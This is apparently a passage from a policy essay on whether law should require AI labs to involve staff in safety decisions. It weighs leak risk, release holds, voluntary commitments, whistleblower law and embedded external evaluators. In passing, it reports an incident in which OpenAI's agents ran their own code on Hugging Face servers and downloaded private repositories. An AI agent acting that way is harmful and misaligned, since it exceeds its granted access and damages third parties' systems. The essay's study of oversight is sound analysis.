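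Leaks are the most obvious risk. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. LawAI warns that a law protecting public disclosures about dangerous capabilities too broadly could make those capabilities easier for criminals or foreign powers to copy.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see the information. Suppose each person with access to a test record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 0.2 per cent with 20 readers (1 − 0.9999^20) and about 39 per cent with 5,000. The real probabilities are unknown and surely vary between people, but the comparison supports giving the most sensitive records to a few representatives and only a description of the tests to everyone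 else. That description might include the fact that a model had only one attempt at each task, which would do little harm if competitors learned it.

A formal channel might even reduce leaks. LawAI suggests that a government reporting process could partly address companies' worries about trade secrets, especially if it were the only legally protected route. An employee with a recognised place to report a concern has less reason to discuss it with a friend at another organisation. But if the government process were the only protected route and officials ignored the report, the employee would have no legal protection for raising the concern elsewhere.

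Participation also requires less disclosure than outside scrutiny, because most of the people involved already work at the company. Some security risk remains, because a representative with clearance for every safety test would be a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Labs would have to protect that person's account at least as well as an executive's.

A hold under the illustrative rule could delay a release by up to about two weeks. The Hugging Face breach also caused delays, including to the release of OpenAI's Astra model. Still, holds would save labs time overall only if they were unusually accurate. If a serious incident sets a lab back five weeks and each hold sets it back two, more than two in five holds would have to prevent such an incident, which seems unlikely.

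The case for holds has to rest mainly on the harm they would prevent to other people. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which was a serious intrusion but far from a catastrophe. A lawmaker who thinks much worse accidents are likely could reasonably accept many unnecessary holds, while one who agrees with the anonymous House Democrat might accept very few. People disagree so much about the probabilities that it is impossible to show, to everyone's satisfaction, that holds would do more good than harm.

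Staff might also use a safety channel for other complaints. The letter about military AI suggests how this could happen. If a lab had to consult its employees about a model it planned to sell to the armed forces, many might object to the customer rather than to the safety tests. This would not necessarily be an abuse of the channel, because an autonomous weapon can be unsafe. But the lab could not give a technical answer to an employee who thinks it should never work for the military.

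A rule could limit the burden by requiring each written objection to identify the test, safeguard or result it disputes, and by letting the company give one answer to everyone who raised the same point. The first requirement would exclude some sincere ethical objections, which employees would have to pursue through a union or in public.

The premise is unproven because nobody has measured the burdens or benefits at a lab. It is most convincing for confidential reports and written replies, which impose little burden and leave management in control of the schedule, and much less convincing for a power to stop a release.

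### Premise 5: only a legal mandate would be enough

Labs could adopt participation duties voluntarily, legislators could strengthen whistleblower law, or outside evaluators could do more of the checking. Each alternative would use some of what lab staff know.

| | What it learns from staff | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary participation | Whatever the lab asks | The lab, which can stop asking |
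| Stronger whistleblower law | What an employee decides to disclose | Legislators and courts |
| Outside evaluators under contract | What staff tell them within the agreed scope | The lab and the evaluator |
| Mandatory participation | Answers and objections before specified decisions | Legislators, though the lab still decides |

#### Voluntary adoption

The US government relies largely on voluntary commitments. In late September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

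*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that companies under such a system share only what they want to. It notes that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who was METR's contact, and his two colleagues only two days after the signing. The reasons are still in dispute, so the dismissals are not good evidence that the company broke its promise. OpenAI's slow disclosure of the German wiki incident is better evidence for the commentary's argument.

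One advantage of voluntary schemes is that they are easier to change. A lab can try a staff council for six months and then revise it, whereas the three-sentence American rule on consulting chemical workers has not changed since 1992. But the Aviation Safety Action Program, which is also voluntary, lapsed at several airlines during disputes over discipline, when pilots needed it most.

Competition makes a voluntary hold even harder for a lab to keep, because a company that lets its staff delay releases may lose customers to one that does not. In its statement on "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI said it hoped to develop ways of slowing down alongside other labs and under the government's leadership. A mandate would impose the same delay on every lab it covered, but not on labs in other countries.

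#### Stronger whistleblower law

LawAI recommends that any federal whistleblower law for AI include a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office that might also respond to reports. Such a law would be easier to pass than participation duties, because even some prominent opponents of AI regulation have supported protecting whistleblowers.

Lawmakers in New York City have also considered giving whistleblowers a share of any fines that their reports lead to, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Rewards could help someone who expects to lose a job and valuable stock. But they would not apply to hazards that break no law, and they might encourage a few people to wait until a small problem became a large violation.

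None of these measures would have required OpenAI to consult the team that noticed the messages in May. Whistleblower law cannot replace a participation mandate, but it would still be necessary under one, because staff would not give honest answers if the company could punish them for it.

#### Outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the most serious alternative. They work inside the lab with access similar to an employee's, but do not depend on it for a salary or hold its shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding evaluators in September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access.

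Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case for embedding external evaluators in labs. Evaluators who test only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. External evaluators can also compare several labs, and they may have expertise that a small safety team lacks.

Their main weakness is that the lab usually sets the terms. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training and its own response. The investigators therefore did not examine why the internal team's observation in May had not reached the company's leaders. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls on drafting and redactions.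 It stands by its conclusions and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

At Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, which is much better than a silent redaction, but readers still have to take a lot on trust.

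SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has social ties with lab employees and a small staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority. The verdict is too harsh, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk assessments, but an evaluator that needs a company's invitation is not equivalent to a regulator.

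OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

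That restriction prevents the publication of unverified rumours, which is reasonable. But if an engineer told Apollo about a problem that left no record, OpenAI could keep the details from the public by declining to confirm them.

Evaluators need help from lab staff in any case. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of AI incidents to be able to interview employees. Six outsiders cannot read everything that thousands of people and their AI agents produce, so they will often depend on someone inside to tell them where to look. Staff could also use an ally who has the technical knowledge to support an objection and does not report to a manager at the lab.

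The last premise is only partly right. A mandate seems necessary for the protections a company would be most tempted to withdraw during a dispute, such as access to test records, a reasoned reply and freedom from punishment. It is less clear that the law should also require staff councils or holds before any lab has tried them. Legislators could start by requiring labs to let elected staff representatives meet embedded evaluators without a manager present, and by protecting what they say there.
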